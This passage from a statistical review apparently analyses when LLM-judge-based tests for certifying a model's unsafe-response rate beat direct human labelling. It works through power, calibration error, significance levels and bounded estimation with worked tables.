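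Feng and colleagues also give a version of the condition that uses the actual numbers of failures and safe responses in the calibration set. This version matters when the set happens to contain few failures. For a judge that is 92% accurate on both kinds of response, the left side is 0.71. With the expected 15 failures among 100 labels, the right side is 0.62, so the judge-based test has more power. With only 10 failures, the right side is 0.72 and the direct test has more power, because so few failures give a poor estimate of the TPR. A sample of 100 contains 10 or fewer failures about one time in ten.

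This version is hard to use, though, because the developer knows the numbers only after labelling the sample. By then, a sample with 10 failures would pass the direct test, whose limit is 17. The inequality also compares the judge-based test's power for that particular set of labels with the direct test's average power over all sets. Neither test's guarantee covers choosing between them after seeing the labels, so the developer has to choose beforehand, based on an assumed failure rate.

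### A simpler rule: the squared correlation must exceed one half

The theorem involves four quantities, so it is hard to see at a glance how good a judge must be. A closely related rule uses only the judge–human correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the judge's label and the human label, with unsafe coded as 1 and safe as 0.

The rule comes from treating the problem as one of estimation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimate behind the test of Feng and colleagues is the Rogan–Gladen correction,

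estimated failure rate = (R̂_J − f̂) / (t̂ − f̂),

where t̂ and f̂ are the estimated TPR and FPR. The flag rate is below the translated tolerance exactly when this estimate is below α, provided t̂ is larger than f̂. It is natural to ask, then, whether the corrected estimate has a smaller variance than the plain share of failures among the human labels.

The judge's labels vary for two reasons. Some responses are unsafe and others are safe, and the judge treats the two groups differently. This contributes a variance of (TPR − FPR)²·R_M(1−R_M). The judge also gives different labels to responses within the same group, which contributes

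R_M·TPR(1−TPR) + (1−R_M)·FPR(1−FPR).

Together they make up the total variance R_J(1−R_J), and ρ² is the share that comes from the difference between the groups:

ρ² = (TPR − FPR)²·R_M(1−R_M) / [R_J(1−R_J)].

With unlimited judge labels, the calibration noise is the within-group part divided by n_M, or R_J(1−R_J)(1−ρ²)/n_M. Dividing by the square of Youden's index gives

variance of the corrected estimate = R_M(1−R_M)·(1−ρ²) / (n_M·ρ²).

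The variance of the direct estimate is R_M(1−R_M)/n_M. Using the judge therefore multiplies this variance by (1−ρ²)/ρ², which is less than 1 only if ρ² is greater than one half. In the running example, this factor is 0.46 for the good judge, which has a ρ² of 0.68, and about 3.5 for the poor judge, which has a ρ² of 0.22.

Lee and colleagues prove the same condition without mentioning correlation. Their Proposition 6.1 compares the two variances in terms of the judge's accuracy on each class, and rearranging its large-sample form gives ρ² ≥ 1/2. For a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, they find that accuracy must exceed 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or 85.4%, even in the most favourable case, where half of all responses are failures. With a 90% accurate judge, the judge-based test has more power only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. With 95% accuracy, the range starts at about 6%.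 When they measured seven current judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, none met the condition.

The proposition also has a finite-sample version, which accounts for the chance that the calibration set contains few examples of one class. Its condition is so conservative that, with 100 labels and a 95% guarantee, even the good judge in the running example fails it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a judge that fails it may still give the more powerful test.

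A judge with a ρ² of 0.4 lowers power even though its labels carry information, because the judge-based test uses human labels only to calibrate the judge, not to estimate the failure rate directly. A weak judge cannot make up for the loss of that direct evidence. Methods that also use the direct evidence avoid the loss, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which such methods have a strictly smaller variance than a Rogan–Gladen correction.

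### Why the two rules differ

The rules weight the calibration errors differently. Feng and colleagues estimate the flag rate of a borderline model, a quarter of whose responses would be unsafe, so an error in the estimated TPR moves the translated tolerance by 0.25 times that error. For the corrected estimate, the weight is 0.15 because 15% of the tested model's responses are unsafe. Variances use the squared weights, so the TPR term in the theorem is (α/R_M)² times the corresponding term for the corrected estimate, or 2.8 times in this example. For the FPR term, the ratio is ((1−α)/(1−R_M))², or 0.78.

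For a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, the two changes nearly offset each other. The theorem requires an accuracy of 91.2%, and the simpler rule requires 90.7%. The gap is much wider for a judge that misses failures but raises no false alarms. The theorem then requires a TPR of 0.77, while the simpler rule requires only 0.54.

Both rules are valid, but the theorem describes the test in Algorithm 1, while the ρ² rule suits the confidence interval of Lee and colleagues. The rules agree when the model's failure rate equals the tolerance and diverge as the failure rate falls below it. A developer using Algorithm 1 can take ρ² > 1/2 as a quick first check, but it is unreliable for a judge that misses many failures.

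### Why accuracy and agreement do not settle the matter

Developers usually describe a judge by how often it agrees with humans, but a judge with higher agreement can have lower power. The table ranks six hypothetical judges in the running example by power, compared with 0.79 for the direct test. The "required" column is the right side of the theorem's condition.

| TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Youden's index squared | Required | ρ² | Power |
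|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 93% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 82% | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.36 | 1.35 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Two of the judges are about 95% accurate. With one, the test is nearly certain to certify the model. With the other, the test has less power than the direct test, because the judge misses 30% of failures. That judge's accuracy is still high because most responses are safe and it rarely mislabels those. A judge that labelled every response safe would be 85% accurate here, but it couldn't distinguish failures from safe responses.

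Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, has the same problem. The judge with a TPR of 0.90 gives more power than the one with a TPR of 0.70, but its kappa is lower (0.67 compared with 0.77). Feng and colleagues note more generally that such measures describe how well a judge agrees with annotators, not whether a model's failure rate is below a limit.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should choose judges by Youden's index or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses. They reason that a judge with a higher index preserves more of a true difference between models. They tested this in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three random judges and five models to rank. Choosing by balanced accuracy led to the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared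 with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common score that doesn't count the safe responses a judge correctly passes.

This is good evidence for ranking models by their raw flag rates, which does not require estimating the judge's error rates. Certification does require those estimates, and they add calibration noise that Youden's index does not measure. In the table above, the judges with rates of 0.80/0.05 and 0.95/0.20 have the same index but powers of 0.77 and 0.67. False alarms reduce power more than misses do here because 85% of the responses are safe.

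Collot and colleagues also report two pairs of judges from safety and formatting evaluations, each checked against 1,000 labelled responses. Their counts are enough to calculate ρ².

| Judge | Share of positives | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Youden's index | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, judge A | 8.3% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 85% | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Case 1, judge B | 8.3% | 0.57 | 0.08 | 90% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
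| Case 2, judge A | 20% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 83% | 0.225 | 0.12 |
| Case 2, judge B | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 84% | 0.20 | 0.17 |

In both pairs, judge B has higher accuracy and judge A has a higher Youden's index. The judges in the first pair have nearly the same ρ², while in the second pair judge B has a higher ρ² because it has no false positives. The theorem also ranks judge B higher in the second pair if the tolerance is 25%. All four judges have a ρ² far below one half, so the choice between A and B would matter less than the decision to use either in place of the human labels.

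Collot and colleagues object to correlation and kappa because both change with the share of unsafe responses in the labelled set. The objection is fair when ranking judges on an arbitrary set of examples, but in certification a judge's usefulness does depend on how often the tested model fails. The risk is calculating ρ² on a set whose share of unsafe responses differs from the tested model's. Developers often aim for calibration sets with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses. On such a set, the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 has a ρ² of 0.64, but for a model that fails 15% of the time, its ρ² is 0.48. The developer should estimate TPR and FPR from the calibration set, then calculate ρ² with the failure rate expected of the tested model.

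## How do the significance level, the tolerance and the direction of the test change the answer?

Theorem 5.4 gives the condition for the judge-based test to have more power than the direct test. This condition doesn't depend on the significance level ζ, so a judge that meets it when the developer accepts a 10% risk of certifying an unsafe model also meets it at 1%. But in samples of about 100 labels, the significance level can change which test has more power.

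### Where the significance level disappears

Feng and colleagues calculate the direct test's margin from the tolerance, as z·√(α(1−α)/n_M), both in Algorithm 2 and in their formula for the test's power. NIST does the same in its handbook.

The proof of Theorem 5.4 instead uses the simplified margin z·√(R_M(1−R_M)/n_M). With this margin, the direct test has power Φ(D − z) and the judge-based test has power Φ(J − z), where D and J are their signal-to-noise ratios. z therefore cancels when we compare which test has more power.

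To restore the original margin, let s_α = √(α(1−α)) and s_R = √(R_M(1−R_M)). The direct test's power is then

Φ( D − z·s_α/s_R ),

and z no longer cancels. For a tolerance of 0.10 and a true failure rate of 0.05, s_α/s_R is 1.38. Each unit of z therefore costs the direct test 1.38 standard deviations, but it costs the judge-based test only one. The judge-based test avoids the extra cost because nearly all its noise comes from the calibration set, and that noise is the same whether the developer is computing the margin or the power.

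### The extra term

The judge-based test has more power when J − z is greater than D − z·s_α/s_R. Dividing by D and simplifying gives

J/D > 1 − E, where E = z·(1 − α − R_M) / [√n_M·(s_α + s_R)].

The simplification uses the identity α(1−α) − R_M(1−R_M) = (α − R_M)(1 − α − R_M), which removes the distance to the tolerance. Squaring both sides gives the theorem's condition with one change:

(TPR − FPR)² > (1 − E)² × [the right side of Theorem 5.4].

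This holds as long as E is below 1. E doesn't depend on the judge. It is proportional to z, so a stricter significance level lowers the standard a judge has to meet. E is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of human labels, which is why the theorem is correct in the limit. E grows as the two failure rates fall, and at tolerances of 1% and below it can exceed 1 with 100 labels.

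In the running example (α = 0.25, R_M = 0.15, 100 human labels), the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 fails the theorem's condition but still gives slightly more power than direct testing because of the extra term, E. At ζ = 0.05, E is 0.125, which lowers the requirement from 0.76 to 0.58, below the judge's value of 0.64. At ζ = 0.01, the difference in power is larger, with 0.60 for the judge and 0.49 for direct testing.

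The paper makes the same substitution in the finite-sample version of the condition, so ζ is missing there too. Feng and colleagues set ζ to 0.05 in all their experiments, so those experiments could not have revealed the dependence on ζ.

### An example in which the ranking changes

Suppose the tolerance is 0.10, the model fails 5% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The square of Youden's index is 0.72, below the 1.23 that the theorem requires, so by the theorem the developer should use the direct test. The table gives the power of each test with 100 human labels and unlimited judge labels, using the normal approximation. The last column shows how many human labels the direct test needs to match the power of the judge-based test.

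| Significance level | Direct test | Judge-based test | Human labels for equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 81 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 133 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 266 |

The direct test has more power at the 0.10 level, as the theorem predicts. The judge-based test has more power at levels below about 0.077, and its advantage is clear at 0.01, although neither test is likely to certify the model at that level. The number of labels in the last column is proportional to z², so it doubles when the level drops from 0.05 to 0.01.

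With 400 labels, the theorem is right at all three significance levels. At 0.05, the direct test has a power of 0.99 and the judge-based test has a power of 0.97. At 0.01, their powers are 0.92 and 0.88.

### What survives in the exact test

The example has only about five failures in 100 labels, too few for the normal curve to be accurate. The next table therefore uses the exact binomial test.

| Significance level | Failures allowed | Actual type I error | Direct test, exact | Judge-based test |
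|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 5.8% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2.4% | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.8% | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The last column replaces the normal approximation for the judge-based test as well, by summing over every possible number of missed failures and false alarms in a calibration set with five failures and 95 safe responses. The normal formula understated this test's power, because a judge with a TPR of 0.90 catches all five failures 59% of the time, and at the 0.05 level the model then always passes. The test's guarantee still holds, because a borderline model typically produces about ten failures in the calibration set, and with that number it passes only about 3% of the time.

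With 100 labels, the judge-based test has more power than the direct test at all three significance levels, including 0.10, where the direct test previously had more. The judge-based test's advantage is larger at 0.05 and 0.01 than at 0.10.

Part of that lead comes from the particular sample size. At the 0.05 level, the exact test's actual false-positive rate is less than half the allowed rate. With 103 labels instead of 100, the test could allow five failures, and its power would rise from 0.44 to 0.59. The SAS documentation describes this sawtooth pattern, which can matter more than the choice between the tests.

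A developer could avoid the loss of power at 100 labels by using the normal cut-off, which allows five failures at the 0.05 level and gives a power of 0.62, but the true type I error is then 5.8%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) studies this trade-off in general. Exact intervals have at least the stated coverage at every true rate, while the shorter approximate intervals have it only on average. Thulin calculates how much longer the exact intervals are and how much larger a sample they require.

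The large-sample result is more robust. With 400 labels at the 0.05 level, the exact direct test allows 29 failures and has a power of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the judge-based test. The direct test is still more powerful, but the difference is too small to matter much.

### Raising the tolerance

A higher tolerance α allows more failures, so it makes certification easier, and a lower R_M describes a safer model. Just after the theorem, Feng and colleagues wrongly call both cases "stricter certification scenarios" and write that they require a better judge.

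The claim about a lower R_M is correct for failure rates below one third, because both parts of the theorem's right side then grow as R_M falls. The claim about α is true only for some judges. The numerator of the right side is

α²·A + (1−α)²·B, where A = TPR(1−TPR)/R_M and B = FPR(1−FPR)/(1−R_M).

As the tolerance α rises, uncertainty about the TPR contributes more and uncertainty about the FPR contributes less. Their sum is U-shaped, with its minimum at α = B/(A + B). Above that point, a higher tolerance raises the requirement, as the paper states, but below it, a higher tolerance lowers the requirement.

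A safe model has a failure rate below α, so the falling part of the curve matters only if the curve's lowest point is above R_M. This happens exactly when FPR(1−FPR) is larger than TPR(1−TPR), which means the FPR is closer to one half than the TPR is. A judge that catches nearly every failure but raises many false alarms meets this condition. For a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, the lowest point is exactly at R_M, so a higher tolerance always requires a better judge.

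The table compares two judges for a model that fails 15% of the time. The over-cautious judge has a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.15, which gives a squared Youden's index of 0.69. The lenient judge has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01, which gives 0.62.

| Tolerance | Required of the over-cautious judge (has 0.69) | Required of the lenient judge (has 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
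| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.37 |

When the tolerance rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the over-cautious judge starts to meet the condition and the lenient judge stops meeting it.

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues plot the boundary between good and bad judges for several tolerances, and report that a higher tolerance moves the boundary upwards and shrinks the region where a judge helps. The region does shrink at the low-FPR end. For the same model, a judge that never raises a false alarm needs a TPR of 0.77 at a tolerance of 0.25 and 0.82 at a tolerance of 0.30. But the region grows at the high-FPR end, where a judge that catches every failure can have an FPR of up to 0.16 at the lower tolerance and 0.18 at the higher one, so the two boundaries must cross.

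None of this means that a higher tolerance can reduce the judge-based test's own power. With unlimited judge labels, the effect of α on its signal-to-noise ratio has the same sign as

α·TPR(1−TPR) + (1−α)·FPR(1−FPR),

which is never negative. The requirement rises for the lenient judge only because direct testing gains power faster. At a tolerance of 0.30 and 100 human labels, the direct test certifies the model in the table 98% of the time, so the developer has little reason to use either judge.

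With 50 labels, using a judge can increase power more. The normal approximation gives the direct test a power of 0.80 at that tolerance, compared with 0.91 for the over-cautious judge and 0.84 for the lenient one. The lenient judge has more power than the direct test even though it fails the theorem's condition, because the extra term reduces its requirement from 0.80 to 0.57.

A regulator who wants a stricter standard could lower ζ or α, but the two changes affect the choice of test differently. Lowering ζ favours the judge-based test, whatever the judge. Lowering α favours the judge-based test if the judge mainly misses failures, but can favour direct testing if the judge mainly raises false alarms.

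### Testing whether a model is unsafe

So far the developer has had to prove that a model is safe. An auditor may instead want to prove that a model already in use exceeds its tolerance, which reverses the hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: R_M ≤ α, the model meets the tolerance.
- Alternative: R_M > α, the model fails too often.

A type I error now means judging an acceptable model unsafe, and power is the probability of detecting an unsafe one. NIST's example of the factory that changed its wafer process is a test of this kind.

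Both tests work as before, except that the margin is now above the tolerance instead of below it. The direct test rejects the null hypothesis when the measured failure rate is at least α + z·√(α(1−α)/n_M), and the judge-based test does so when the flag rate is far enough above the translated tolerance. Feng and colleagues consider only certification, but their large-sample condition applies unchanged because the distance between R_M and α still cancels.

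The extra term does change. Repeating the derivation gives

J/D > 1 + E,

with the same E as before. A judge now has to be better than the theorem requires, and the additional demand grows as the significance level becomes stricter.

The sign changes because yes-or-no labels vary more when the rate is closer to one half. In certification, the tested model's failure rate is below the tolerance. The direct test's margin reflects the larger variation at the tolerance, so it is wide compared with the scatter of the model's own results. An unsafe model has a failure rate above the tolerance, so the margin is narrow compared with that scatter. The mismatch that costs the direct test power in certification therefore gives it power in detection. (This assumes that α and R_M add up to less than one, which is true in almost any safety evaluation.)

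The next table swaps the two failure rates from the earlier example and keeps the same judge, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. Both columns use 100 human labels, a significance level of 0.05 and the normal approximation.

| | Certifying a safe model (α = 0.10, R_M = 0.05) | Exposing an unsafe model (α = 0.05, R_M = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's index squared | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Required by the theorem | 1.23 | 0.55 |
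| Required with the extra term | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Power of the direct test | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Power of the judge-based test | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In both columns, the test that the theorem predicts will have more power actually has less. E is 0.27 in both, which is large enough to reverse each prediction. For the unsafe model, a stricter significance level increases the direct test's advantage. At ζ = 0.01, the direct test has a power of 0.49, compared with 0.34 for the judge-based test. The judge-based test matches the direct test at about 363 human labels, where both detect the unsafe model 98% of the time.

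The direction of the test also changes the number of labels a developer needs for direct testing. In a NIST example, a manager wants a 90% chance of detecting that a production line's defect rate has risen from 10% to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula gives 102 items. Showing that a line with a 10% defect rate is below a 20% limit takes 109 items at the same significance level and power.

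### Few false alarms in the calibration set

The direct test's lead in the detection example is less secure when failures are counted in whole numbers. With 100 labels, the exact test rejects the model only if there are ten or more failures, which gives a power of 0.55 instead of 0.68. Because of the sawtooth in power, the auditor would do better here with 95 labels, where the exact test requires only nine failures and has a power of 0.62.

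The judge-based test no longer keeps its type I error rate at 5% in this example, which is a more serious problem. For a borderline model and a calibration set of five failures and 95 safe responses, the rate is about 9%, calculated by summing over the possible results.

In detection, the dangerous error is an underestimate of the FPR. It lowers the translated tolerance, which makes an acceptable model look worse than it is, and it also narrows the margin. In certification, the dangerous error widens the margin, and the wider margin partly offsets the error. With an FPR of 0.05, 95 safe responses produce fewer than five false alarms on average, and two or fewer 14% of the time. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion*, a 2009 article in the Journal of Official Statistics, makes the general point that accurate one-sided intervals are especially hard to construct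 when the distribution of an estimated proportion is skewed.

The pseudo-counts of Lee and colleagues also work in this direction, lowering the error in the example to about 5%, but they reduce the power to roughly one half. An auditor with this judge and about 100 human labels is better off counting failures directly.

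## Why do more judge labels not replace human labels?

A developer whose judge-based test has too little power can easily collect more judge labels. These make the estimate of the flag rate more precise, but only human labels show how often the judge is wrong. Feng and colleagues formalize this in Theorem 5.3, under which the judge-based test always has less power than the known-rates test when n_J is large. They call the difference the "oracle gap".

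### The ceiling on power

In the known-rates test, the only noise is the sampling error of the flag rate, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_J. The signal stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit and the power approaches 1. In the judge-based test, the calibration noise remains, so even with unlimited judge labels the power stops at

ceiling = Φ( (TPR − FPR)·(α − R_M) / √[ α²·TPR(1−TPR)/n₁ + (1−α)²·FPR(1−FPR)/n₀ ] − z ),

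where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and safe responses in the calibration set. The number of judge labels no longer appears.

The table applies this to the running example (α = 0.25, R_M = 0.15, ζ = 0.05) and the judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. It uses the normal approximation and assumes that failures make up 15% of each calibration set.

| Human labels | Direct test | 1,000 judge labels | 10,000 judge labels | Unlimited judge labels |
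|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.601 | 0.631 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.990 |

With 100 human labels, about 220 judge labels are enough to match the direct test. Increasing the number of judge labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the power from 0.963 to 0.988, and adding any number beyond that raises it by only another 0.002. At 10,000, the flag rate accounts for less than 4% of the variance, and more judge labels can reduce only that part. A developer with 25 human labels would gain far more from labelling another 25 by hand than from adding any number of judge labels.

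The known-rates test has a power above 0.999 with 1,000 judge labels. With the poor judge from the earlier example (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.20), it needs about 940 judge labels to reach a power of 0.99, compared with about 330 with the good judge. If developers knew a judge's error rates, they could make up for a worse judge by running it on more responses. But they have to estimate those rates, so a worse judge also lowers the maximum power they can reach by adding judge labels.

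| TPR | FPR | Ceiling with 100 human labels | Human labels for a ceiling of 0.80 | Human labels for a ceiling of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 94 | 130 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 297 | 411 |

The direct test needs only 103 and 137 human labels for the same two powers, so the poor judge nearly triples the amount of human labelling, even if its own labels cost nothing. (The figure of 40 for the good judge is optimistic, since 40 labels contain only about six failures and the normal approximation is rough there.)

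Feng and colleagues read their theorem as proof that any valid test with estimated rates has less power than a test with known rates. Their proof covers only Algorithm 1, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* contains results that support the broader reading. With known rates, the variance of the best estimate of the failure rate is

R_M(1−R_M) / (n_M + ρ²·n_J),

so each judge label is worth ρ² of a human label. For the good judge, ρ² is 0.68, and 10,000 judge labels are worth about 6,850 human ones. When the same human labels also have to reveal the judge's error rates, the variance never falls below R_M(1−R_M)(1−ρ²)/n_M, even for an estimator that also counts the human-labelled failures directly. Unlimited judge labels then make 100 human labels worth at most about 317.

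### How quickly the estimated rates improve

Feng and colleagues tested the estimated rates on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments that people labelled for toxicity. They varied the number of human labels, n_M, from 25 to 100 and repeated the estimation 1,000 times. The average estimates stayed stable, and their standard deviation fell in proportion to 1/√n_M, as theory predicts for proportions calculated from yes-or-no labels.

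In the running example, this rule gives the estimated TPR a standard deviation of 11 percentage points with 25 human labels and 5.6 points with 100. The estimated FPR has smaller standard deviations, 4.7 and 2.4 points, because most responses are safe.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their cut-off correctly captures the uncertainty. The check isn't enough to show this, because a mean and a standard deviation don't measure skew. The judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0 would pass the same check, yet with that judge the test certifies a borderline model 12.5% of the time.

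### Choosing which responses to calibrate on

If human labels are the bottleneck, a developer can try to get more out of each one by changing the mix of failures and safe responses in the calibration set. The calibration variance has the form a/n₁ + b/n₀, and for a fixed total it is smallest when n₁/n₀ = √(a/b). Lee and colleagues apply this to their confidence interval. For a judge with low error rates, their rule is approximately

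n₁/n₀ = [R_J/(1−R_J)] · √[(1−TPR)/FPR].

A judge that misses many failures but raises few false alarms calls for more failures in the calibration set. Since the developer doesn't know TPR and FPR beforehand, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot:

1. Collect a few responses of each kind, such as ten failures and ten safe responses, and run the judge on them.
2. Estimate TPR and FPR with pseudo-counts, and combine them with the flag rate to calculate the best split of the whole budget.
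3. Collect the rest of the calibration set to match this split, keeping at least the pilot number of each kind.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with an equal split in simulations with 200 calibration labels, 1,000 judge labels, a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10. They report that it gave shorter confidence intervals, as it did with other error rates and with 500 calibration labels. They show the gain only in graphs, but their variance formula implies that, for a model that fails 15% of the time, the interval is about 10% shorter than with an equal split if the pilot estimates the rates correctly.

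An equal split is a weak baseline for a model that rarely fails. A random sample of 200 responses from the same model would contain about 30 failures and give an interval just as short as the adaptive method's. At a failure rate of 5%, the random sample gives a slightly shorter interval, because the adaptive method's rule uses the flag rate, which is then well above the failure rate.

The best split is also different for Algorithm 1, which weights the calibration errors by the tolerance. The next table gives the ceiling on power in the running example for three ways of splitting a calibration set of 100.

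| Calibration set | TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 | TPR 0.70, FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (15 failures, 85 safe) | 0.990 | 0.73 |
| Equal split | 0.980 | 0.97 |
| Best split | 0.994 (25 failures, 75 safe) | 0.98 (61 failures, 39 safe) |

The mix of failures and non-failures in the human-labeled set hardly matters for the good judge. But for the judge that misses 30% of failures, a better mix turns a test that is worse than direct testing into one that almost always certifies the model. Most of that gain comes from including more failures, and an equal split gives nearly all of it without a pilot.

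A developer has to pay for human labels to learn which responses are failures. At a failure rate of 15%, people have to label about 67 responses to find the ten failures for the pilot, and about 407 to find 61. With 407 random labels, the developer could certify this model by the direct test practically every time. Looking for failures only among the responses that the judge has flagged would make the estimated TPR 1, because the judge has caught all of those failures by definition.

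Choosing the share of failures in the calibration set helps only when a stock of labelled failures already exists, for example from tests of earlier models. The judge must also catch those old failures at the same rate as the new model's failures. The calibration set can no longer be used for a direct test, because its share of failures doesn't reflect the model's failure rate.

### Adding outside knowledge of the judge

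If a developer already knows the poor judge's exact FPR from other evaluations, the ceiling on statistical power with 100 human labels rises from 0.42 to 0.75. Knowing the exact TPR instead raises it only to 0.58, and the FPR is easier to establish because safe responses are plentiful. Both ceilings are below the direct test's power of 0.79.

Outside knowledge usually comes as a range. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues propose "bounded estimation", in which the developer sets a lower and an upper limit for each rate. If an estimate from the calibration set falls outside its range, the nearest limit replaces it. They also replace the calibration terms in the safety margin with simulated variances, which are smaller because the limits reduce how much the estimates can vary.

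Feng and colleagues tried two kinds of range for the judge's TPR and FPR. The loose range assumes only that the judge is at least as good as a coin toss, with a TPR of at least 0.5 and an FPR of at most 0.5. The tight ranges keep each estimate within 1%, 2.5% or 5% of its true value. They report that these bounds consistently reduce the type II error, most of all with fewer than 50 human labels. They describe the results as preliminary and don't give the size of the reduction in the text. The appendix describes a synthetic experiment, but its plots are for two other datasets: Jigsaw, which contains hate speech, and SafeRLHF, which contains model responses with human safety labels.

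The tight ranges require far more precise knowledge of the judge's TPR and FPR than a developer is likely to have. For a judge with an FPR of 0.05, even the widest tight range runs from 0.0475 to 0.0525. Estimating the FPR that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about 29,000 human-labelled safe responses. The loose range is realistic, but it doesn't help with the good judge in the running example, because that judge's estimated TPR almost never falls below 0.5. The experiments don't show how much a developer would gain from a plausible range between these extremes, such as a TPR between 0.85 and 0.97.

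### What wrong bounds do to the type I error

Feng and colleagues warn that the test can lose its validity if the true rates lie outside the bounds. Suppose a developer is confident that the judge catches at least 90% of failures, but it really catches 80%, with an FPR of 0.05. For a borderline model, about nine out of ten calibration sets give a TPR estimate below 0.90, which is then raised to 0.90. This makes the translated tolerance about 0.26 instead of 0.24 and leaves almost no margin for error in the TPR. As a result, a borderline model passes more than a third of the time instead of 5%.

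More human labels make this worse. With 1,000 labels instead of 100, the margin for the FPR shrinks but the error in the TPR stays, and the borderline model passes about 96% of the time. A developer can see the problem in the calibration set, where the judge misses about 50 of 250 failures. Developers should always check the estimates before applying the bounds, and distrust a bound that the estimates repeatedly reach.

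In certification, setting a lower limit too high is dangerous because overestimating either rate raises the cut-off, whereas setting an upper limit too low only reduces power. An upper limit on the estimated TPR is therefore a useful safeguard, provided the developer computes the margin from the limited estimate. For the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0, limiting the estimated TPR to 0.95 lowers the type I error from 12.5% to about 1.4%, because it rules out estimates of exactly 1. In the running example, the same limit has practically no effect on power, because it only changes the estimate for calibration sets with which the model passes easily anyway.

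### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, which first appeared in April 2026, develops the idea of limiting the judge's rates into a full estimation method. Instead of estimating TPR and FPR first and correcting the flag rate afterwards, it looks for the combination of failure rate, TPR and FPR that makes all the labels together most probable. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

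n₁₁·log(R_M·TPR) + n₁₀·log(R_M·(1−TPR)) + n₀₁·log((1−R_M)·FPR) + n₀₀·log((1−R_M)·(1−FPR)) + m₁·log(R_J) + m₀·log(1−R_J).

The first four terms cover the calibration set, where n₁₁ is the number of failures the judge caught, n₁₀ the number it missed, n₀₁ the number of false alarms and n₀₀ the number of safe responses it passed. The last two terms cover the responses that only the judge labelled. It flagged m₁ of these and passed m₀.

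The constraints come from the calibration set itself. For each rate, the method starts from a uniform prior and computes a 75% credible interval, a range that contains the rate with 75% probability given the data. If the judge catches 14 of 15 failures, the interval for the TPR runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start from the simple estimates of the failure rate, TPR and FPR in the calibration set.
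2. Move all three a small step in the direction that increases the log-likelihood.
3. If TPR or FPR has left its interval, move it back to the nearest end, and keep the failure rate between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for 200 steps.

The experiments compare this method with an unconstrained version of the same likelihood, the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ and related estimators that use the human labels both as direct evidence and to correct the judge. The Jigsaw experiment estimates the error rate of a small Qwen classifier, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The SafeRLHF experiment uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge to estimate how often Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, gives unsafe responses.

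The constraints lower the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true failure rate, by up to about 9% on both datasets. Since this error is roughly proportional to 1/n_M, where n_M is the number of human labels, the gain is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. This is only a small part of the gap to known rates, as expected, because the intervals contain no new information about the judge.

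A stratified version reduces error more. It divides the responses into three equal groups by the judge's confidence in its own label, estimates separate rates in each group, and assigns more of the human labelling to groups where the judge is less certain. The developer knows the judge's confidence before paying for any human labels, so they can allocate the budget this way without having to find failures first. The stratified version lowers the mean squared error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when human labels are scarce. A 30% reduction has the same effect as adding about 43% more human labels.

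The experiments show these gains in estimation but don't measure the power or type I error of a certification test. This matters because a biased estimate can have a low mean squared error. The paper analyses the bias in the simpler case where the developer fixes TPR and FPR at single values. If those values are wrong, larger samples don't remove the bias. In the running example with the good judge, overstating the FPR by one percentage point lowers the estimated failure rate by about 0.93 points, while overstating the TPR by the same amount lowers it by 0.16 points.

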